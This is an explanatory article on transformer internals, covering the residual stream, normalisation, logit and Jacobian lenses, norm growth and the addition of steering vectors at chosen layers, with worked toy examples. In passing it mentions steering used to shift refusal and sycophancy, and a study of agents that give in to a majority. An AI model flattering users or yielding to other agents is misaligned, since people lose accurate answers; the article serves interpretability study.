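# The transformer residual stream and the effect of adding vectors to it at chosen layers

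## Tokens, layers and hidden states in a language model

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The network holds a list of numbers for each piece of text, and its layers, roughly a dozen to a hundred of them, change that list one after another. In the standard design, each layer adds to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Someone with access to the computation can also add a vector of their own to the total at a chosen layer. The remaining layers then run on the result, so the vector's effect on the next word depends on everything the model computes afterwards. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the behaviours that people have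 shifted this way.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, whose only function is to continue a text from left to right. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is tiny by present standards but has the same basic design as much larger models.

### From text to one vector per token

A tokeniser, a fixed program that comes with the model, splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a set vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Its tokeniser splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, with each space attached to the word that follows it. It splits rarer words into several tokens.

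Each token then gets its embedding, a vector of d numbers that the model learned in training. A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, and two vectors of the same length add entry by entry. The width d is 768 in GPT-2 small. It is 2,880 in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A token has the same embedding at every position, so embeddings alone would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same three vectors. GPT-2 distinguishes them by adding a second learned vector to each embedding that depends only on the token's position, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains. Many later models encode position during attention instead of changing the embedding.

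Position t starts with the vector h_t^(0). The network applies L blocks in turn, and h_t^(ℓ) is the vector at position t after block ℓ. These vectors are the hidden states. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the five-token prompt produces 5 × 13 = 65 hidden states of 768 numbers each.

### What a block does

A block has two steps, attention and then a small feed-forward network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only step in which positions affect one another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its basic action as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The paper also explains that a model with no blocks could use only the present token, so the best it could learn is which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In the example prompt the present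 token is " is", so for the model to answer "Paris", attention has to move information about " France" from position 4 to position 5.

It works as follows. An attention step consists of several heads running side by side, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the normalised state at every position by three learned matrices. (Multiplying by a matrix turns one vector into another whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones.) The results are a query, a key and a value for each position, short vectors of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position j ≤ t: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length, here 8, and puts them through the softmax function,

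softmax(s)_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)),

where exp(s) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power s. Every score becomes a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, and one more matrix turns the average back into d numbers, which the model adds to the state at t. Suppose a head working at " is" gives weight 0.8 to " France" and 0.05 to each of the other four tokens, itself included. Four fifths of the average then comes from the value at " France".

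The condition j ≤ t means no position receives information from a later one. Some models restrict attention further. In gpt-oss, every other attention layer covers only a window of 128 tokens.

The MLP, by contrast, processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes on transformer notation, describes it as a two-layer network. One matrix expands the state from d numbers, often to 4d, a nonlinear function acts on each of those numbers, and a second matrix brings the result back to d. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Models such as gpt-oss replace the single MLP with multiple MLPs called "experts", 128 per block in the larger version, and a small router scores them for each token. The experts still process each position separately.

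Two equations sum up the block. Let u_t^(ℓ) be the state halfway through block ℓ, and let N stand for normalisation, a rescaling whose formula comes next. Then

u_t^(ℓ) = h_t^(ℓ−1) + Attn^(ℓ)( N(h_1^(ℓ−1)), …, N(h_t^(ℓ−1)) )

h_t^(ℓ) = u_t^(ℓ) + MLP^(ℓ)( N(u_t^(ℓ)) )

Attn takes in all positions up to t, while MLP takes in only position t. Both work on a normalised copy of the state and add their output to the un-normalised state. GPT-2 and gpt-oss both use this design, called pre-norm, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives the same equations for most decoder-only models. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, so the total itself changed scale at every step.

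### Normalisation

States tend to grow longer as block after block adds to them, and a component that received them raw would have to cope with inputs of very different sizes. The common remedy in recent models is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. For a vector x = (x_1, …, x_d),

RMS(x) = √( (x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε )

N(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x)

The g_i are learned factors, one for each of the d entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 instead uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then usually adds a learned offset.

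With all g_i equal to 1 and ε ignored, the vector (1, 2) has root mean square √((1 + 4)/2) ≈ 1.581, so N(1, 2) ≈ (0.632, 1.265). The vector (2, 4) gives the same result, because doubling the entries also doubles the divisor. The input to a component after an RMSNorm therefore depends on the direction of the state but hardly at all on its length.

### From the last state to the next token

After block L, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit. The softmax turns the logits into the output distribution, which gives each token a probability.

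In GPT-2 small, W_U has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and the same table supplies the token embeddings at the start. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains the model from random weights, reports a total of 124,439,808 parameters. The shared table holds about 38.6 million of them, nearly a third.

The model computes logits at every position, but generating text requires only those at the last position. For the example prompt, these are the scores for the token that follows " is". The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to choose the next one.

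A model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens is small enough to work the last step by hand. Its tokens are "yes", "no" and "maybe", their rows in W_U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the last hidden state is (1, 2). The logit of "yes" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, the first entry of the state. The logit of "no" is the second entry, 2, and the logit of "maybe" is 0 for any state. Without normalisation, the exponentials of the three logits sum to 11.107, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities.

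| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability without normalisation | Probability with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.293 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.551 |
| maybe | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.156 |

The last column is calculated from the normalised state (0.632, 1.265). The order is the same as before, but the distribution is flatter because RMSNorm has shortened the state, which brings the logits closer together. LayerNorm would be useless in a model this small, because subtracting the average from two entries and dividing by the standard deviation always gives (−1, 1) or (1, −1), unless the entries are equal.

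The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so without normalisation "no" is exp(2 − 1) ≈ 2.718 times as probable as "yes".

The version without normalisation is unrealistic, but its algebra is much simpler, and theorists have used models like it in research. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results for a model that has one free vector per context and one matrix that turns it into logits, with no blocks or normalisation in between. They then check the predictions on eleven language models.

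### The cache of keys and values

During generation, the software runs only the newest token through the network at each step and reuses stored results from earlier tokens. To produce the hundredth token, for example, it runs only the 99th through the blocks. This works because the condition j ≤ t prevents any state from depending on a later position. Appending a token therefore leaves every earlier state unchanged, along with the keys and values that the heads computed from it. The computation at a new position uses only those keys and values from earlier positions, so the software stores them for each block. The heads compare the new token's queries with the stored keys, and the software adds the token's own keys and values to the store.

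In GPT-2 small, the store of keys and values grows by 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers with every token. Newer models reduce this growth. In gpt-oss, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the storage per layer from 8,192 numbers per token to 1,024.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, the cache is named `past_key_values`. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* notes that when the cache is in use, the library returns the last hidden state for the newest position only. This can surprise anyone who records states during generation.

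### Places inside a block, and the numbering of layers

The two block equations contain three states that a researcher can record at each position: h_t^(ℓ−1) before attention, u_t^(ℓ) between attention and MLP, and h_t^(ℓ) after the MLP. The last is also the first state of the next block. In TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting and editing the internals of language models, the three states are called resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses x_pre and x_mid for the first two.

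Some models, including GPT-J, have no hidden state between attention and the MLP, because they run the two in parallel on the same input and add both outputs at once. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) therefore count 2L states from L blocks if the two steps run in sequence and L states if they run in parallel.

A state is easily confused with the vector just added to it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists a single access point, attn.hook_out, as both the residual stream after attention and the attention output. The residual stream after attention is u_t^(ℓ), while the attention output is u_t^(ℓ) − h_t^(ℓ−1). The reference page for the code, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, correctly ties resid_mid, the state after attention, to the input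 of the second normalisation.

Papers number layers differently, so "layer 7" in two papers can mean different vectors. In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026), which measures the length of hidden states at various depths, layer 0 is the embedding output, so layer 7 is h^(7). Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trains classifiers on hidden states to detect harmful requests. He numbers the blocks from 0, so his layer 7 is the state after the eighth block, h^(8). Vigneaux and colleagues number every place where they record a state, which gives 26 places in the 12-block model BERT-base. The state after the last block, called "layer 12" in an earlier study, is their number 25.

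Hugging Face's library returns hidden states as a list with L + 1 entries, the embedding output first and then one per block. These entries correspond to h^(0) to h^(L), except that some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it, according to the documentation. Tsatsos checked the source code (version 5.19.0) for two widely used model families, Qwen2 and Llama. In both, entries 1 to L − 1 are the raw states after each block, but entry L is the last state after the final RMSNorm, so the list doesn't include the raw h^(L).

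| State | Hugging Face list (Qwen2, Llama) | TransformerLens | Tsatsos | *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h^(0), the embedding | entry 0 | resid_pre of block 0 | not used | layer 0 |
| h^(1), after the first block | entry 1 | resid_post of block 0 | layer 0 | layer 1 |
| h^(L), after the last block | missing; entry L is N(h^(L)) | resid_post of block L − 1 | missing; layer L − 1 is N(h^(L)) | layer L |

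This can make a calculation wrong without producing an error message. Subtracting entry L − 1 from entry L does not give what the last block added, because entry L has been normalised and entry L − 1 has not. Applying the final normalisation to entry L before multiplying by W_U normalises it twice. The effect on Tsatsos's results was small because only one of his classifiers used the last layer. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, follows the opposite convention. Its guide *Hidden State Extraction* specifies that the last layer's saved states do not include the final normalisation.

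## The residual stream as a running sum

Every block adds its output to the state that came in, so the state after the last block is one long sum. Let a_t^(ℓ) be the attention output of block ℓ at position t, and m_t^(ℓ) its MLP output. Put together, the two block equations become

h_t^(ℓ) = h_t^(ℓ−1) + a_t^(ℓ) + m_t^(ℓ)

The same equation one layer down gives h_t^(ℓ−1). Substituting it in, and repeating this all the way down to the embedding, gives

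h_t^(L) = h_t^(0) + (a_t^(1) + m_t^(1)) + … + (a_t^(L) + m_t^(L))

Researchers describe a block as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Every write enters the sum with weight one, so what block 2 wrote is still a term in the sum after block 12, although a later block may have added something that cancels it. The equation also holds between any two layers, so h^(9) is h^(4) plus whatever blocks 5 to 9 wrote. Because the stream holds only the total, two different sets of writes that add up to the same vector give the next block the same input at that position.

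### From highway networks to transformers

The design comes from image recognition, where people wanted to train deeper networks. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) gave each layer a learned gate T with values between 0 and 1. The layer's output is T·H(x) + (1 − T)·x, where H is the layer's usual function. A gate near 0 keeps the old value, and a gate near 1 replaces it. On handwritten digits, ordinary networks got much harder to train as depth increased from 10 to 100 layers, while highway networks did not. In a trained 50-layer highway network, most values stayed constant over many layers.

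*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) dropped the gates and used plain addition, F(x) + x, but then applied a nonlinear function to the result, so the total still changed between additions. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues moved that function inside the branch F, so the main path contained only addition. They also wrote out the unrolled sum above.

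If every layer multiplies the old state by λ before adding its output, a write from k layers back arrives multiplied by λ^k. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" reports how such scaling affected a 110-layer image classifier. With plain addition, the network misclassified 6.61% of test images. Halving both the old state and the new output at every step raised the error to 12.35%, and halving only the old state made training fail.

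Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained residual network with 54 of them. Each deletion barely changed the error, except at the few blocks that change the image's resolution. In a network without shortcuts, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Their explanation is that data can pass through or skip each of n blocks, which makes 2^n paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes only half of them.

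The sum has L + 1 terms if one counts whole blocks, however many routes there are. The routes are not themselves terms, because block 2's output for h^(0) + b^(1), where b^(1) is block 1's write, generally differs from the sum of its outputs for h^(0) and b^(1) separately.

### The account of Elhage and colleagues

Elhage and colleagues based a method for analysing language models on this equation, and most later work uses their terms. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries information between layers.

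Each attention head in a layer adds its own vector to the residual stream, and that vector does not depend on what the layer's other heads write. This is hard to see in code, which usually joins the heads' averaged values into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks of columns, one per head, turns the product into a sum of one vector per head. The final state of the residual stream in GPT-2 small is therefore the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs, the embedding and some constant offsets.

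Layers that are far apart are implicitly connected through the residual stream. If a neuron in block 1 writes along the direction w_out, and a neuron in block 5 takes the dot product of the state with its input weights w_in, the first neuron contributes its activity times w_in · w_out to that dot product, because the state is a sum. For whole layers, the later layer's input weights are multiplied by the earlier layer's output weights to give a matrix. Elhage and colleagues call its entries "virtual weights" because the model doesn't store this matrix. If w_out = (−1, 1), the virtual weight is 1 for w_in = (0, 1) and 0 for w_in = (1, 1). In the second case, the later neuron gets nothing directly from the earlier one.

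Parts of the stream can also serve as memory. A head in GPT-2 small works with 64 numbers while the stream has 768, so it reads from and writes to only a small subspace (a limited set of directions). If one head writes in directions that another does not read, the two do not interact. A block can write a result that a much later block reads, and the result stays in the stream until something cancels it.

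The stream has limited space, though. An MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and the same number have yet to read from it.

A component can remove a vector from the residual stream only by adding its negative, and some components seem to do this. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output direction is nearly opposite to their input direction, and attention heads that attend mostly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They call these findings hints and note that such components may erase information only in certain contexts.

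The last claim is that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the individual entries of a hidden state have no special status. Applying the same rotation to every hidden state, and a matching rotation to all the matrices that read and write them, leaves every dot product unchanged. In the toy model with two dimensions, a quarter turn takes the state (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and the rows for "yes" and "no" to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the logits are still 1 and 2. This doesn't hold for MLP neurons, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change its results.

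Elhage and colleagues reached these results by simplifying the transformer. Most of their paper is about models with at most two layers and no MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They call the omission of MLPs a major weakness. Without MLPs, and with the attention weights held at their recorded values, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens and split into one term per route. An MLP's nonlinear function prevents this split. The paper also leaves out normalisation, except in an appendix.

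In his undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to the word "linear" here. The last state is linear in the outputs of the blocks, but those outputs depend on the blocks' inputs. Adding v to the state after layer q changes the input to every later block, and therefore its output, so the last state does not simply change by v. Hewitt adds that a network without shortcuts is "linear" in the same sense, with weight one on the latest output and zero on all the others.

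As the objection says, the architecture doesn't guarantee that an added vector will have a simple effect. But the shortcuts do carry an early write to the end unchanged, regardless of what else happens on the way. The write has weight one in a transformer's last state and weight zero in that of the other network.

### Splitting the logits

Suppose the toy model has two blocks. Its embedding is (1, 0), block 1 writes (−1, 1) and block 2 writes (1, 1), so the total is (1, 2). The −1 from block 1 cancels the embedding's first entry. Without normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of its row in W_U with this total, so each write adds its own term to the logit.

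| Source | Vector | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Block 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

This is direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as multiplying the output of a single layer or head by the unembedding matrix. It attributes the higher logit for "no" to block 1, which changes the gap between "no" and "yes" by 2. Block 2 raises both logits equally, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged and only makes "maybe" less likely.

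The method counts only a write's direct effect on the output. Block 1's write was also part of block 2's input, and the table doesn't show what block 2 would have written without it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a head gets a low score if its write starts to favour the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, even though the answer depends on that head.

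### What normalisation does to the sum

Once a model normalises the last state, its logits are no longer linear in the writes. RMSNorm divides the toy state by 1.581, so the writes contribute 0.632, −0.632 and 0.632 to the "yes" logit, and 0, 0.632 and 0.632 to the "no" logit. These contributions still add up to the logits of the normalised state, 0.632 and 1.265, because every write is divided by the same number. Dividing each write by its own RMS instead would give (1.414, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which add up to the wrong logits, (1.414, 2).

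The shared divisor depends on the whole sum, so removing one write changes what every other write contributes to the logits. Without block 2's write, the state is (0, 1), and the logit of "no" after normalisation is 1.414. Adding the write lowers that logit to 1.265, even though direct logit attribution gives block 2 a contribution of +0.632.

A model with only two dimensions exaggerates this error, but the error is also large in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution, calculated with the scale held fixed, with the true change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the last state and normalised again. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence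 interval 30% to 66%).

The learned factors g_i in normalisation multiply each entry by a constant, so one can merge them into the next matrix and get the same results. One can merge LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned offset in the same way. That leaves the division, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a variable weight on everything that passes through a given normalisation. They concede that this makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different layers.

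Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, for a total of 300 steps with GPT-2 small and 800 with GPT-2 XL. On ordinary text, the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) rose by about 0.03 to 0.1. In the altered GPT-2 small, the attribution error was exactly zero.

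In the one bad failure, the XL model's average loss on an unfiltered collection of text rose from 2.4 to 130 because its predictions were extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss hardly changed. The altered models also differ somewhat internally from the originals, so an exact attribution in an altered model is only a guide to the original.

### Trained models do have preferred axes

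Training makes some axes differ from others, which the rotation argument does not rule out because it concerns only what the architecture permits. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a handful of entries in the hidden states are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These "massive activations" occur at a single position, usually the first, and barely depend on the text.

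Massive activations also illustrate how writes to the residual stream persist. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) traced them in several small networks, where they typically appeared in early layers and remained in the stream. In versions without residual connections, they still appeared early but mostly did not spread to later layers.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites earlier work in which setting just the few largest to zero made a model collapse. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a later finding that suppressing them does no harm in some models.

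Vemula's experiment used models of 160 and 290 million parameters, in which the largest dimension was on average 34 and 28 times the size of the median one, respectively. Vemula gave the models a separate, protected channel for their output to test whether outliers arise only because one stream has to hold both intermediate results and the output. An outlier also formed in the new channel, at 7 times the median in the larger model, which suggests that it serves some function. However, normalising the queries and keys in an ordinary model reduced the ratio to 6.8 without visibly hurting performance.

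The training algorithm seems to matter a great deal. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, with one chosen to avoid favouring particular axes. After training on a trillion tokens, the model did not show the usual outliers.

The outlier dimensions can distort measurements of hidden states. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* lists earlier results showing that they can dominate the cosine similarity between two states, a standard measure of how closely their directions agree. In the last layer, these dimensions also add a constant bonus to the logits of frequent tokens.

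### Reading intermediate states

If the state is a running total, one can look at the subtotal. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the state after each block:

lens(h^(ℓ)) = softmax( W_U N(h^(ℓ)) )

This is the logit lens, which is equivalent to deleting all the later writes and computing the model's prediction. In the toy model, it gives the following results.

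| State | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^(0) = (1, 0) | 0.673 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| h^(1) = (0, 1) | 0.164 | 0.673 | 0.164 |
| h^(2) = (1, 2) | 0.293 | 0.551 | 0.156 |

The guess flips from "yes" to "no" at block 1 and becomes less certain at block 2. Some descriptions, such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leave out the normalisation. Omitting it preserves the ranking under RMSNorm if the factors g_i are all equal, but changes the probabilities.

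The lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at layer 5 as at the output, but training doesn't enforce this. Belrose and colleagues examined this assumption in 2023. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they found that hidden-state statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, that the readouts are biased toward certain tokens and unreliable in early layers, and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

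Their remedy, the tuned lens, passes the state through an extra map, A_ℓ h + b_ℓ, before the unembedding, with a separate matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes training both to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The same paper found that very frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers.

Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, it may do so from clues in the state even when the model itself has only reached an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way. They find it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying unspoken intermediate steps.

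Gurnee and colleagues propose a Jacobian lens instead. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how much each entry of a last-layer state changes in response to a small change in each entry of h^(ℓ). They average this matrix over a thousand prompts and over pairs of positions in which the last-layer state is at the same position as h^(ℓ) or a later one. The readout is softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h^(ℓ))), where J_ℓ is the averaged matrix. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the readout is the same as the logit lens.

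In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens readouts went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" through successive layers, then switched to the rest of the word in the last few. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gives readable results where the logit lens does not, but in roughly the first third of the model its output is also mostly noise.

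The plain logit lens is still widely used in 2026, with precautions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies it only to the last ten layers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that repeating an analysis with tuned lenses made little difference, though the repeat used only 100 prompts and one random seed.

*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, uses the logit and Jacobian lenses side by side. The researchers downloaded existing Jacobian lenses for two model families from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens came from the base model, so they computed a new one for the version they were studying.

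Most of these papers, including *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), count a high readout score as evidence that a value is present in the state in a form the output layer can use, but not as evidence that later blocks use it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a readout can also miss information the model depends on, because that information may never appear among the top tokens.

### How the length of the state grows

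A running sum of vectors tends to get longer as more vectors are added. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, and recorded the length of the hidden states at every layer. Between layers 5 and 41, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. This pattern is common, but growth in GPT-2 small is faster than exponential, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the length falls over some of the layers. The length at the first position in the prompt follows a different curve, with a huge increase at the start.

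In *Intrinsic Structure*, a study of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, Dhor and Chen (2026) also note that the residual vector's length grows with depth. They therefore model each layer with its own distribution of states.

To make the state 4.5% longer, an added vector must have 4.5% of the state's length if it points in the same direction, but 30% if it is at right angles, by Pythagoras' theorem. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention and MLP outputs were too small to explain the growth if they were unrelated in direction to the state, so they must point partly along it. They also found that the weights account for much of the growth. The attention weights get larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and in layers 30 to 43, MLP outputs grow at the observed rate even when the inputs are random and of fixed size.

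It is less clear why training leads to this growth. Heimersheim and Turner guess that normalisation is the reason. To erase a vector, a block has to write its exact negative, but it receives only a rescaled copy and would have to work out the scale. It is easier to write new information slightly larger than the old, so that the old fades by comparison. Some cancelling must still be possible, because the length falls in some models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead explains the growth as a learned signal of depth, which the network expresses through the factors g_i of its RMSNorm layers.

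In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows 4.5% per layer, so it doubles about every 16 layers. A vector of fixed size, whether added by a block or by a researcher, is therefore half as large relative to the state as it would have been 16 layers earlier. Some newer designs suppress this growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports states with norms about 120 times smaller than in a standard model of the same shape.

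## What it means to add a vector at a chosen layer

Blocks are not the only possible source of terms in the running sum, because a researcher can add one too. A pair of a layer ℓ and a token position t is called a site. For a chosen set S of sites, the intervention is

h_t^(ℓ) ← h_t^(ℓ) + α v_ℓ  for every (ℓ, t) in S

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the state before any later component uses it. The direction v_ℓ is often called a steering vector, the number α sets the strength, and their product δ = αv_ℓ is the added vector. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction. In the toy model, adding 2 × (1, 0) after the last block changes the state from (1, 2) to (3, 2). Without normalisation, this raises the logit of "yes" from 1 to 3, above the logit of "no".

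If S contains several layers, the edits interact, because the state at the second layer already reflects the edit at the first.

### What a description has to specify

The formula leaves several choices open, including where in the block to add the vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) adds it to a layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. A vector added to u_t^(ℓ), between attention and the MLP, changes the input to that block's MLP, whereas one added after the block does not. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which aims to make answers more truthful, shifts activations inside selected attention heads, but this still amounts to adding a vector to the stream. A head's averaged value a is multiplied by an output matrix W_O, and W_O(a + z) = W_O a + W_O z, so a fixed shift z inside the head adds the fixed vector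 W_O z to u_t^(ℓ).

The choice of positions matters because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, which leaves the prompt's stored keys and values unchanged. Adding the vector only at prompt tokens changes those keys and values instead. The edit can then reach the answer only through them, except at the first new token, which the model predicts from the last prompt state.

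In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to make a model bring up a given concept, adding them either at every position or at only four prompt tokens. On a small set of school arithmetic problems, Gemma-2-9B got 93.0% right without steering, 68.4% with a vector at four tokens, and 8.6% with one at every position. But the four-token vectors steered less well on these long prompts, scoring 0.49 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency.

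A value such as α = 1 means nothing without the length of v. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps whatever length comes out of its averaging, and rescales vectors to a common length only when it compares ways of building them. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, divide each direction by its own length, so α alone sets the size. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, also use a direction of length 1, but multiply it by the length of the current state:

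h ← h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.1, the added vector is then a tenth as long as the state at every site, no matter how much the states grow with depth.

| Study | Layers | Positions | Size of the added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | input of one layer | a stretch as long as the prompts behind the vector | raw difference times a coefficient, typically below 15 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | one | all after the user's prompt | raw mean difference times α |
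| *Steering Awareness* | one, about two thirds of the way up | last prompt token | raw mean difference times α |
| Choi and Weber | three of 80 | all | length 1 at each layer |
| Lu and colleagues | one | last prompt token and all response tokens | α times the length of the state |
| Bao and colleagues, four-token version | one | first two and last two prompt tokens | learned in training |

### When the added vector is a bias

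Adding the same vector at every position after a block has exactly the same effect as changing that block's bias, a constant offset that the block adds to its output. To see this, write the MLP's two matrices as W_1 and W_2, their biases as b_1 and b_2, and its nonlinear function as φ. Block ℓ computes

h_t^(ℓ) = u_t^(ℓ) + W_2 φ( W_1 N(u_t^(ℓ)) + b_1 ) + b_2

Adding αv to both sides gives

h_t^(ℓ) + αv = u_t^(ℓ) + W_2 φ( W_1 N(u_t^(ℓ)) + b_1 ) + (b_2 + αv)

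The right-hand side is what the block would output, without any intervention, if its bias were b_2 + αv. Nothing earlier in the computation depends on b_2, so u_t^(ℓ) is the same in both cases. Every later block then receives the same states at every position, so the logits are the same. The two versions therefore assign the same next-token probabilities at every step of generation.

Many recent models have no b_2, so the equivalent change is to add a b_2 to the block. In GPT-2 small, the change affects 768 of about 124 million parameters. Adding vectors at several layers is equivalent to changing one bias per layer.

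*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) treats steering vectors this way. It trains one vector per layer, initialized to zero, and its code adds that vector to everything the layer outputs. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe steering as a change to the bias of any linear step in the network. This matches an addition to the residual stream only if the step writes directly into the stream, as W_2 does. A change to b_1 passes through φ first, so its effect on the stream varies with the input.

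The proof works only if the same vector is added at every position, in both the prompt and the generated text. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", but this is only approximately true, because a bias applies at every position and they add their vectors at only some. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) departs further from a bias by using a separate vector for each position of the response, added just before the unembedding.

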